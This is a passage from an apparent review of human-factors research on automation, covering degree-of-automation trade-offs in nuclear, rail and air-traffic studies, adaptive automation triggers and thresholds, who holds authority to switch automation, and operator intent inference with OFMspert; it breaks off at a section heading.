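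Wickens and colleagues base their case mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. If three aids of increasing degree each produce significantly better performance than the last, tau is 1. If only the third performs significantly better than the others, tau is 0.82. The team averaged the values across experiments.

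| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of a higher degree in individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, no relation in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, little or no relation in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, no relation in 4, higher in 2 |

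All four averages are in the predicted direction. The routine benefit is well supported, and the loss after a breakdown is statistically significant (p = 0.03). The awareness result barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the workload result narrowly misses it. Because the method uses only ranks, a delay of one second and a delay of one minute count the same if both are significant. A small experiment that fails to detect a real difference counts as showing none. The team also accepted some errors, such as following wrong advice from an aid, as signs of lost awareness. This makes it harder to show that lost awareness causes poor performance, because the same kind of error can be evidence of both.

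The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that operators become much more vulnerable once an aid chooses actions for them, because making the choice themselves keeps them aware of the situation. Onnasch's team drew this conclusion after picking out six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that choose an action. In these experiments, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

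However, the −0.90 has a narrow basis. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and Onnasch co-authored both. The explanation is plausible, but two experiments from overlapping teams cannot establish a general threshold. Endsley and Kaber had also found higher awareness when the computer did the selecting.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those four the military participants were working outside their expertise. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance in one of the four, worse in another, and no difference in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, so as of 2014 the prediction about failure had hardly been tested on professionals. That experiment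 found no significant effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning reported such a test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). They used data from a 2002 experiment by the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. The experiment took place in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Eight licensed crews each worked with four degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system, from carrying out every step by hand to having the computer do much of the work.

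Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, one of which failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because its next step required that valve to be closed. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Then a disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system into use. Finally, the reactor tripped and the stuck valve caused trouble again. The valve and the disturbance were different in each condition.

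The researchers found that degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. This trend was large (partial eta-squared of 0.30), accounting for about 30% of the variation that remained after the analysis had removed other known sources, such as differences between participants.

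The operators' own opinions, however, were less favorable at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides about four Halden studies, also reports that operators rated their cooperation with the automation as significantly worse and had significantly more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop.

The slides also cover an experiment in a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance under failure. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and could ignore the procedure system, which may explain the lack of effect. In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Specialists searched the records for moments when the crew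 had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred, but the study had no comparison condition with less automation.

### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the 2019 study. Some are much better than others.

They argued first that the trade-off concerns what happens when an aid breaks down or gives bad advice, whereas in this experiment a valve stuck and the procedure system worked as its designers intended. An aid built for managing faults might well help people handle one if the aid itself keeps working. This distinction is fair, but the case is hard to classify. The Halden researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning, listed the experiment's performance result under routine performance in their 2018 table, then presented it a year later as performance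 under failure. In a later slide presentation, *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, Wickens gives a stuck hydraulic valve as an example of automation failure. By that definition the experiment did include one, although it was mild, since a procedure that stops at a step does not mislead anybody.

The most damaging objection concerns the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of process parameters, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Rating everything at the end also gives the crew time to work out what happened. The Halden group had designed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure. The eye-tracking measure had agreed moderately well with a standard awareness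 test in two earlier studies, but that supports the eye tracking more than the questionnaire. The finding that awareness rose is therefore weak evidence against the trade-off.

An experiment with only eight crews can also easily miss a moderate effect. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (power = 0.94), but they still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The analysis could have missed a smaller effect, but the sample size is now a much weaker objection.

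Another complaint was that the study did not measure routine performance. Without that measure it could not show a trade-off, but it could still test whether operators responded worse to a fault under a higher degree of automation, and it found no sign of that. The last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' ratings. Designers should take the ratings seriously, because experienced crews may notice a problem before it shows up in a performance score. But the ratings could also reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, and the trade-off is a claim about what operators do as well as how they feel.

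The study therefore does not refute the trade-off, but it does show that professionals working with more automation do not inevitably perform much worse when a fault occurs in the plant. How they perform when the aid itself gives wrong advice is still largely untested.

### Rail signallers and a newer nuclear experiment

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson studied professionals using automation they already worked with every day. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, controlled simulated trains at three levels of automation. At the low level, they set every route by hand. At the medium level, the system sent trains along fixed paths that the signaller had set up. At the high level, a system called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains. Each session lasted 30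 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

| Automation | Workload before closure (scale of 1 to 9) | Workload after closure | Performance over the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Medium | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| High | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

As predicted, workload fell and punctuality improved with more automation during normal running. When the platform closed, workload rose by 1.9 points with high automation and by about 1.1 in the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues attribute the larger rise to signallers suddenly having to get involved. With high automation, signallers had spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute period sitting back and watching, compared with about 20 seconds when they set the routes by hand. Even after the closure, workload was lowest with high automation.

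The signallers could also restrain Automatic Route Setting by placing electronic reminders, which are intended to protect a closed section of track and stopped the system from sending trains there. They used the reminders far more with high automation than in the other conditions. In effect, they reduced the system's authority at one place while it continued to run the rest of the railway.

The experiment does not show whether more authority makes failures worse. The automation never broke down, although signallers could not rely on its decisions during the disruption. The simulator gave one score for the whole session, so the researchers could not measure performance before and after the closure separately. They also did not measure situation awareness. Performance did not differ significantly between medium and high automation, so the medium level gave much of the benefit.

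*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. Here too, high automation gave some of the best combined results, along with the level just below it, called consensual operation. If an aid that needs the operator's agreement does about as well as one that does not, a designer gives up little by requiring agreement. But a combined score can favour a design that is excellent in normal operation and poor in recovery, so the ranking doesn't show how severe a failure would be.

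### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve grew into a wider dispute in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) and a journal invited other researchers to respond. They argued that a definition can be too narrow or too broad to be useful. If only a breakdown of the automation's own parts counts, many accidents involve no automation failure. If anything the operator did not expect counts, researchers could be comparing events with little in common. They proposed three main kinds:

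- **Elementary failures**, in which a function is lost or goes wrong because of a fault in its own hardware, software or power supply.
- **Systemic failures**, in which parts that work as designed produce a bad result together, often because a sensor has supplied false data.
- **Interaction breakdowns**, in which the design misleads the operator, for example through a hidden change of mode.

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009 involved a systemic failure, in which the automatic throttle and the autopilot both followed their rules and neither switched off. A faulty altimeter reading led the throttle to reduce the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown, while the aircraft was still on approach. The autopilot, which used a different altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The aircraft lost speed and stalled before the crew could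 recover it.

Other researchers classify automation failures differently. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification that compares automation with the ways in which people use skills, rules and knowledge. Randall Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) attributes the problem to what the automation conveys to the crew, including when the automation performs as designed and an accident or incident still follows. These views are compatible for an accident investigator, since a bad sensor and an uninformative display can both contribute to an accident, but the choice matters to an experimenter because it determines which event to stage.

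Experimenters have staged a narrow range of events. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures used in 93 experiments on automated vehicles and found that only two experiments used a systemic failure. A typical laboratory failure is also easier to handle than a real one in some respects. It has a single cause and happens when people have little else to do. Participants may meet several failures in an hour, and people detect later ones better than the first. The Halden crews, for example, faced a stuck relief valve in all four of their scenarios, whereas the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes had no such practice with MCAS.

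Failures can be harder to anticipate in the laboratory than at work, because experimenters often make an aid fail at random. Participants can learn how often it fails but not when. A signaller who has used Automatic Route Setting for five years knows that it handles a closed platform badly, and takes over before it makes a mistake. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate the harm from failures that professionals can anticipate and understate it for failures they cannot.

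### Setting limits on authority

There is good evidence that more automation improves routine work, at least up to a point, and moderate evidence from studies of students that it makes breakdowns harder to handle. The size of the second effect is unknown for professionals. These results do not establish a safe degree of automation, but a designer can still compare two designs by estimating how often each will fail and how serious a failure would be.

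Suppose that, compared with an aid that only analyses the problem, an aid that chooses the response saves 2 units of loss each time it works and adds 50 each time it fails. These numbers are invented. The aid that chooses the response is the better choice if it fails in fewer than 2 cases out of 52, or about 4%. If the designer limits the size of each action so that a failure adds only 25 units, and this does not reduce the benefit, the aid can fail in up to about 7% of cases and still be the better choice. None of the experiments described here varied the limits on an action's size or on how often the aid may repeat it, but such limits can reduce the damage from a failure even if the operator is slow to notice it.

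Requiring the operator's approval offers less protection than it seems to. If Onnasch's team is right, the danger begins when the aid chooses the action, before it has any authority to act. An operator who approves the aid's choices all day may be no better prepared to take over than one who only watches. Where manual recovery matters, the operator needs to keep making some of the choices and carrying out some of the actions.

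The Halden dispute also suggests how to test a design before setting its limits. The test should compare at least two degrees of automation, using trained operators, and measure performance in both normal operation and failure. It should include one failure in which the aid stops and another in which it gives wrong advice because of a bad sensor. The first failure each operator faces should be analyzed separately, because an operator may face only one in service.

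## Adaptive automation: when help switches on and who decides

Operators who keep doing part of the work stay in practice, but at the busiest moments they may need to hand that part over too. Automation that changes during operation might meet both needs, which a fixed degree of automation cannot, if it changes at the right time and the operator knows it has changed.

### One task done three ways

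An air traffic controller looks after a block of airspace called a sector. When an aircraft is about to leave the sector, the controller transfers it to the next one and tells the pilot which radio frequency to use. Suppose a computer can also do both tasks.

With static automation, the designers decide once who does the transfers. The computer might handle all of them, in both light and heavy traffic. With adaptable automation, the controller normally does the transfers but can press a button to give them to the computer. With adaptive automation, the computer takes over automatically, for example when the sector holds more than 12 aircraft, and returns the job when traffic eases. The designers still decide in advance which tasks can switch between the controller and the computer.

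The static design leaves the controller with even less to do on a quiet night. The adaptable design gives the controller another decision to make at the busiest times. The adaptive design avoids this, but a controller who has not noticed the automation switch on or off may transfer an aircraft twice, or assume that the computer has transferred one when it has not.

Researchers define adaptive automation differently. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, counts an ordinary autopilot as static because it does not respond to changes in workload, even though the pilot switches it on and off. *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls automation adaptive whether the machine or the operator starts the change. Some of the systems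 it describes are therefore adaptable in the narrower sense.

### Five kinds of trigger

In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues divided the triggers for adaptive automation into five groups: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator, and combinations of these. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) apply these groups to military robots in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

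A critical event is one that designers expect to raise the demand on the operator or endanger the task, such as a reactor trip. The aid can respond as soon as sensors detect the event, before the operator is overloaded. But designers have to anticipate the event, and the trigger doesn't depend on how the operator is coping, so a rested expert and an exhausted novice get the same help.

Event triggers can also catch a mistake by someone who is not overloaded. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe what they call local aiding for a ship's crew who must identify every approaching aircraft and vessel. If one comes within a set distance and the crew have still not identified it, the computer deals with only that contact. Global aiding, by contrast, takes work away from an overloaded crew. Someone who has overlooked a single contact may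 show no sign of strain, so a workload measure would not trigger the help.

Performance triggers respond to results, such as slow reactions or missed targets. They adjust to the individual, but help arrives only after someone has performed badly, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the delay at tens of seconds to many minutes. In the laboratory, researchers often add a secondary task, such as watching a gauge, on the theory that people neglect it when the main task uses up their capacity. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable in a real operations room, where nobody wants an artificial extra job. Scoring the main task is also difficult, because a ship's crew may not know at the time whether they have identified an aircraft correctly.

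Physiological triggers use signals such as brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. These signals require no action from the operator and change faster than performance scores. They still lag, because the body reacts only after the work has become harder. Speaking, moving and strong emotion can all affect the readings, which also vary from person to person. A more serious problem is that operators can compensate for a harder task with more effort, so their bodies show high workload while their performance remains good. An aid that takes over at that point interrupts an operator who is coping.

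Models estimate the operator's state from the situation. A simple model might add up the demands of the current tasks. It can also look ahead, since an air traffic controller's computer has data on which aircraft will arrive in the next ten minutes. But it describes a typical operator, who may not resemble the one on duty. More elaborate models have the same problem. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, simulated a driver's perception, decisions and actions in steps of 50 milliseconds and had an algorithm learn a simpler model from the simulated behaviour. They then treated driving as a game between the automation and the driver, and searched for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. The resulting guarantee holds only for drivers who behave as the model allows, and they did not test the strategy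 with real drivers.

Combining triggers can compensate for the faults of each, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. In an invented example, a heart monitor and a performance score each detect 80% of real overloads and each give a false signal in 10% of normal periods, and their errors are independent. An aid that requires both signals responds falsely in only 1% of normal periods but misses 36% of overloads. An aid that accepts either signal misses only 4% of overloads but responds falsely in 19% of normal periods. Real indicators often go wrong together, which reduces the benefit of combining them.

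### Why one threshold makes an aid flicker

The aid also needs a rule for when a measurement should switch it on or off. Suppose a system estimates a controller's workload every ten seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. The simplest rule switches the aid on at 70 or above and off below 70. Another rule switches it on at 70 or above but off only at 50 or below, and leaves it unchanged in between. Designers can add a minimum dwell time, here 60 seconds, that must pass after each switch before the aid can switch again. The table applies these rules to the same invented readings.

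| Time (seconds) | Workload estimate | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | Off | Off | Off |
| 10 | 71 | **On** | **On** | **On** |
| 20 | 68 | Off | **On** | **On** |
| 30 | 72 | **On** | **On** | **On** |
| 40 | 45 | Off | Off | **On** |
| 50 | 73 | **On** | **On** | **On** |
| 60 | 66 | Off | **On** | **On** |
| 70 | 58 | Off | **On** | **On** |
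| 80 | 48 | Off | Off | Off |
| 90 | 47 | Off | Off | Off |

With one threshold, the aid switches on or off six times in under a minute, mostly because of movements of a few points. Separate thresholds filter out those movements and reduce the number of switches to four. The dip at 40 seconds, perhaps a gap between radio calls, still turns the aid off for ten seconds. The dwell time prevents this, so the aid switches on once and off once.

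The aid's own effect on workload can also cause flicker, even when demand is steady. Suppose the controller's workload is a constant 75 without help and the aid reduces it by 15 points. With a single threshold at 70, the aid switches on, the estimate falls to 60, the aid switches off, the estimate returns to 75, and the cycle repeats. With thresholds at 70 and 50, the estimate of 60 keeps the aid on. The gap between the thresholds must be larger than the relief the aid provides. If the aid reduced workload by 30 points, the estimate would fall to 45 and the aid would switch off despite the 20-point gap. A dwell time would only slow that cycle. A trigger that counts aircraft avoids the problem, because helping the controller does not change the number of aircraft.

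Dwell time can also delay help. In the table, the aid switches off at 80 seconds and cannot come back until 140. If an emergency at 90 seconds pushes the estimate to 95, the controller waits 50 seconds for help. Designers can avoid this by applying the dwell time only to switching off, or by letting a critical event override it.

O'Hara and Higgins compared an aid that rapidly switches on and off to "chattering" alarms, which start and stop as a reading repeatedly crosses its limit. They expected rapid changes to disrupt operators, but found no research that established how long an aid should stay in one state.

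### Does changing the automation help?

An experiment on adaptive automation needs to compare it with the same automation left on all the time. If it is compared only with manual work, any benefit may come from having an aid at all. O'Hara and Higgins found this flaw in several studies, including one by Wilson and Russell in which physiological signals switched on help for people controlling four uncrewed aircraft. Performance improved by 50%, but only relative to having no help.

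Hilburn and colleagues made a better comparison in 1997 with military air traffic controllers. The controllers used a Descent Advisor, which worked out the best path for each descending aircraft. They had it either throughout, only when traffic exceeded a threshold, or only when traffic was light. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rate variability showed a significantly lower workload with the advisor only in heavy traffic than in either other condition. In light traffic, checking the advice may have taken more effort than it saved.

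O'Hara and Higgins also review an experiment with students that separated the effect of the timing of help from the effect of its amount. The students had to keep a moving marker on target. One group received help when electrical activity in their brains indicated high workload. A second group received it on the same schedule as the first, regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The first group tracked the target better and reported lower workload than the other two.

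In David Kaber and Mica Endsley's 2004 experiment, which is often cited in support of adaptive automation, students tracked and eliminated targets while also monitoring a gauge. The automation alternated with manual control on a fixed schedule. The level of automation largely determined the students' performance on the main task and their awareness of the situation. Performance was best at low levels, and awareness was best at intermediate levels. Alternation mainly affected workload and the gauge task. Because the schedule did not respond to the students or the situation, the experiment cannot show whether a trigger would switch the automation at the right moments.

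Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe one of several studies of one person supervising many vehicles. Participants identified targets from an uncrewed aircraft, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the static condition, software took over target identification. In the adaptive condition, it did so only for participants who had noticed fewer than 50% of the changes on the map. Participants in the adaptive condition later noticed more changes than those in the static condition, even though none of them received more help. Those in the static condition noticed more than participants working manually. Both kinds of automation reduced workload.

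Later results were less consistent. De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found no difference in target detection, although adaptive help reduced workload and improved awareness, confidence and trust. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that high automation helped whether or not demand was high, and that switching harmed performance when people were already busy. An adaptive aid makes most of its changes when operators are busy, so the harm from switching has to be small compared with the benefit of the help that follows.

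Help must also go to the right task. Grant Taylor and colleagues had 60 students drive a simulated ground robot while looking for threats in its video and watching a map for changes. Most of the demand was visual. Thirty-one students heard a sound when the map changed, and the other 29 had an aid that steered the robot. Those with the sound correctly identified 55% of the changes, and those with the steering aid identified 42%. Every student used their aid in two modes. In one it was always on, and in the other it switched on and off as demand changed, with a three-minute delay.

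Switching the sound on and off reduced workload, as measured by heart rate variability, compared with leaving it on, while switching the steering aid on and off increased workload. Taylor and colleagues concluded that adapting an aid to demand is useful only if the aid supports the abilities under strain. But part of the result may simply reflect that students whose steering aid switched off had to steer by hand for half the time. The sound was the better-matched aid and improved performance, but in questionnaires, students who had it rated their effort at 74 out of 100, compared with 62 for those with the steering aid, and reported more time pressure.

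Operators who sometimes do a task by hand may also be readier when its automation fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation in 1996. Automation monitored the engines while participants tracked a target and managed fuel. Some participants had to take over engine monitoring for a period, and afterwards they were about 66% better at detecting automation failures. This was the only direct test of adaptive automation and failure that O'Hara and Higgins found. The result suggests a way to soften the routine-failure trade-off, but the participants were not pilots and the task was simple.

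In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) meta-analysed 35 studies. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, the difference between conditions in standard deviations. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

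The safety figure comes mostly from proxy measures such as awareness scores, because experiments rarely produce accidents. Johnson also found the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered the change, smaller benefits when events did, and the smallest and least consistent when performance did. But the comparison conditions include manual work as well as static automation, so the averages have the flaw that O'Hara and Higgins identified. The averages also include systems that users switched themselves. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that flexible help is better than the alternatives tested, but weaker evidence that the machine should decide when to give it.

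### Who should decide

Invocation authority is the right to decide when automation switches on, switches off or changes level. The machine has this authority in an adaptive system, and the operator has it in an adaptable system.

The case for letting the machine decide when to help builds on Rouse's point that people have the least capacity to deal with an aid when they most need one. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of switching on an aid. An operator may also reasonably decide that setting up the aid would take longer than finishing the task. A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot delegate anything, and Vogl and colleagues think that automation that takes over quickly from a compromised pilot would probably save lives and aircraft.

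The main arguments for letting the operator decide are that the aid is then more predictable and that the operator may know something the machine does not, as with the isolated cooling pump at the refinery. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that operators may be unable to predict an adaptive system's behaviour. They would then also have to work out what it had just done, so an aid meant to reduce workload could increase it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that people who value their manual skill may not accept a computer that dictates when they can use it. They see a trade-off in which the adaptable design adds to the operator's workload and the adaptive design is less predictable.

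Experiments partly confirm the trade-off. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) had students supervise several vehicles while the level of automation changed either at the students' command or according to their performance. Students who controlled the changes performed better and felt more confident, but had a higher workload.

*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared letting a computer suggest changes in automation with letting it impose them. Forty novices did a simulated air traffic task while monitoring a gauge. Apart from a control group without automation, each person had help with one of four stages of the work, from gathering information to carrying out actions. Each had one trial with suggested changes and one with imposed changes, and in both trials their performance on the gauge determined when the computer stepped in. While the automation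 was on, people controlled traffic significantly better if the computer had suggested it. Clamann had expected the extra step of accepting a suggestion to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this. The comparison covers only the periods with automation, so the advantage may partly reflect people accepting help at convenient moments, which would be another reason to design the computer to ask first.

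Jürgen Sauer and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting automation in process control, where operators work for hours at a time. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated, highly automated plant, then tested them for four hours in both quiet and loud noise. Events triggered the changes in automation for one group, performance triggered them for another, and the third group made the changes themselves. No group clearly performed best, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The people who controlled the automation themselves managed the plant more actively and were more confident. Johnson reports from this line of research that performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. This may be because being relieved of a task straight after a mistake can feel like a reprimand.

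Sauer's group also compared three ways of giving 60 people control over the automation. Participants could change it whenever they liked, received prompts to consider a change, or had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose to use more automation. People under stress can evidently ask for help in some conditions, contrary to the strongest form of the argument for letting the machine decide when to help. But noise does not take up an operator's time as an emergency does, so the result is little evidence about someone with ten urgent tasks and no time to press a button.

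Designers can also divide the authority to switch on automation between the operator and the system. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that early adaptive systems ask permission to switch on, or announce that they will do so unless the operator objects. The researchers would let the system act without permission for certain urgent safety responses. They also recommend letting operators set the conditions for activation before a mission, as the crew of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did.

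A recent naval design shows how hard it is to keep these arrangements distinct. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) develops a concept for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. Routine manoeuvres can run automatically, while the crew can lock critical tasks before the mission so that they always need human approval. But as described, the approval mode also lets a boat act when a visible veto period runs out. Silence would then count as approval, and the lock would protect much less than it appears to. Four naval experts evaluated the prototypes, and two of them evaluated the final version, which mixes levels of automation. They preferred different levels for different parts of a decision, which is a reason not to give either party invocation authority over everything.

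### Nuclear plants and the regulator's guidance

The nuclear industry has so far chosen operator control. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators can run normal procedures by hand, with step-by-step guidance from the computer, or automatically. If the reactor or turbine trips, the system returns to manual just as the operators' workload suddenly rises, which is the opposite of what an aid for overloaded operators should do. But the system is for normal operation and cannot change the safety systems, so its procedures may no longer suit the plant after a trip.

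O'Hara and Higgins discussed NuScale's design with the company in 2016. NuScale planned to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with at least six licensed operators. It divided the startup procedure into automatic sequences, and an operator checks the result of each one before starting the next. The company also planned for operators to do some automated tasks by hand occasionally to preserve their skills. Some changes to what operators see and hear would need no command, such as silencing a reactor's alarms after a trip, but these don't change who controls the plant.

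The regulator's staff review such designs against a set of guidelines called NUREG-0700, which has five on adaptive automation:

- The design should define the roles of people and machines in advance.
- Operators should have controls for changing the automation.
- If the automation can change without a request, it should warn operators early enough for them to override the change.
- It should identify what triggered the change and what has changed.
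- It should confirm that the change has happened.

In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked whether the guidelines are enough to judge a real system. They were satisfied with the guidelines on keeping operators informed, but found gaps in how the guidelines cover most of the decisions that make automation adaptive. The guidelines do not help a reviewer judge which trigger suits a task, where to set its threshold, how many arrangements of work an operator can keep track of, or how long each should last. They require that operators have time to override an automatic change, but Higgins and colleagues found no guideline on the controls for doing so.

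In the Army's review of the older research, Vogl and colleagues conclude that automation should adjust to real-time assessments of the pilot's workload and the difficulty of the task, and should give ample warning before it hands work back. A workload threshold alone cannot ensure enough warning, because the estimate can fall during a brief pause and rise again before the pilot has resumed the task. The system would also have to predict that the quiet period will last, and keep doing the task if the pilot does not respond.

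## Inferring what the operator intends and detecting errors

An aid needs an estimate of what the pilot is doing before it hands a task back. An error monitor needs the same estimate to judge whether an action is right. That judgement is easy when only one action is right, but often several are. An unexpected action may be a mistake, a different valid method or the start of a new plan.

### Why an unexpected action is hard to judge

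*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reproduces two incident reports from airline crews that show how difficult it is to infer what an operator intends. In the first, a crew had to descend to 27,000 feet before reaching a certain point. The captain wanted to tell the flight computer, falsely, that the anti-ice system would be on, so that it would start the descent earlier. The first officer preferred to enter a crossing point five miles too early. Both were deliberate workarounds, but a monitor that checked entries against the facts would have flagged either one as a mistake. The crew spent so long on the programming that they started down late and crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high.

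In the second report, an aircraft was approaching Atlanta with the autopilot following the runway's radio beam. The captain turned the heading knob when company procedure required it, to prepare for a possible missed approach, but mistakenly pushed it in slightly as well. This switched the autopilot to holding the current heading, and the aircraft drifted towards the parallel approach path before the first officer noticed.

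A different problem arises when the operator changes plans and the aid still has the old one. If a pilot leaves the planned route to avoid a thunderstorm, for example, the aid will treat every later turn as a deviation too.

*Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery* defines pilot errors as deviations from normative activities, meaning standard procedures and the rules of good airmanship. A program can apply this definition only after identifying which procedure the pilot is following. Error detection therefore depends on intent inference, which means working out an operator's task or goal from their actions.

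### How OFMspert links actions to tasks

Christine Mitchell and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a method of intent inference for a NASA centre that receives data from satellites. The operator there watches the data arriving, replaces failed equipment and sets up unscheduled satellite contacts. Mitchell (1990), in *Operator Function Modeling*, describes this work with an operator function model, which sets out what a competent operator might do and when. The model has four levels:

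- **Function:** control the satellite contacts now in progress.
- **Subfunction:** deal with a piece of failed equipment.
- **Task:** find a replacement.
- **Action:** open the equipment schedule.

System events and the results of the operator's actions start and end these activities. For example, a failure starts the subfunction of dealing with it. Several functions can be active at once. The model gives a set of plausible activities but does not predict exactly which one comes next.

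OFMspert, short for "operator function model expert system", uses the model to interpret the operator's actions as they happen. Suppose a computer that processes one satellite's data fails just as a request arrives to contact another satellite.

1. OFMspert receives both events and looks up the functions, subfunctions and tasks that each one calls for. It places them on a "blackboard", a data structure that holds its current hypothesis about what the operator is doing.
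2. The operator opens the equipment schedule. This could help with either the replacement or the new contact, so OFMspert links the action to both tasks.
3. The operator enters a command to replace the failed computer, and OFMspert links it to the replacement task.
4. If an action fits no current task, OFMspert puts it on a list of unexplained actions and tries again as more actions and events come in.
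5. When an event ends a function, OFMspert assesses how well the operator's actions supported it, then clears the function from the blackboard.

OFMspert removes information only when it is certainly obsolete, because deleting an action too early would make the operator seem to have skipped a step. It is similarly cautious in linking each action to every task the action could serve. But if an operator opens the schedule only to find a replacement, OFMspert also counts this as starting on the new contact, so it may be slow to detect that the operator has forgotten that contact.

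Other methods give each explanation a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm lies ahead and there is a 10% chance that the pilot has decided to fly around it. A pilot avoiding the storm turns right half the time, while a pilot who means to stay on the route turns right by mistake 1% of the time. After a right turn, the probability that the pilot is avoiding the storm rises to 85%. In clear weather, the initial chance of a deliberate detour might be 1%. The same turn would then raise it to 34%, so a mistake would be more likely.

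Both methods need someone to list the possible intentions in advance. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (Künzel and Schulte, 2023) addresses helicopter missions that have changed so much that the prepared plan no longer fits. The proposed system uses general domain knowledge to work out which sequence of decisions could explain what the pilot is doing, while allowing for uncertainty about the mission and the surroundings. Künzel and Schulte had not yet built the functions or tested them with people.

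### How often the inferences were right

Mitchell's group tested OFMspert's interpretations in two studies. In the first, an expert judged the purpose of each action in a total of 30 hours of logs from ten operators. In the second, two operators explained their actions aloud as they worked. The table shows how often OFMspert agreed with the expert and with the operators for five of the 13 types of action.

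| Operator's action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with the operators |
|---|---|---|
| Set up equipment for a contact | 100% | 100% |
| Replace failed equipment | 94.8% | 75.3% |
| Check data at the end of the network | 76.5% | 100% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 90.3% | 21.8% |
| Open the list of pending events | 33.3% | 16.7% |

OFMspert did best on commands that have only one likely purpose. The gap was large for equipment schedules. The expert and OFMspert both worked from recorded actions and events, while the operators could say what they were looking for. According to Mitchell, many mismatches arose because the model left out planning and browsing, such as looking up information for a later event. The two studies involved different operators, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, an expert who sees only the logs can agree with the program while both are wrong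 about the operator's purpose.

### An assistant for satellite controllers

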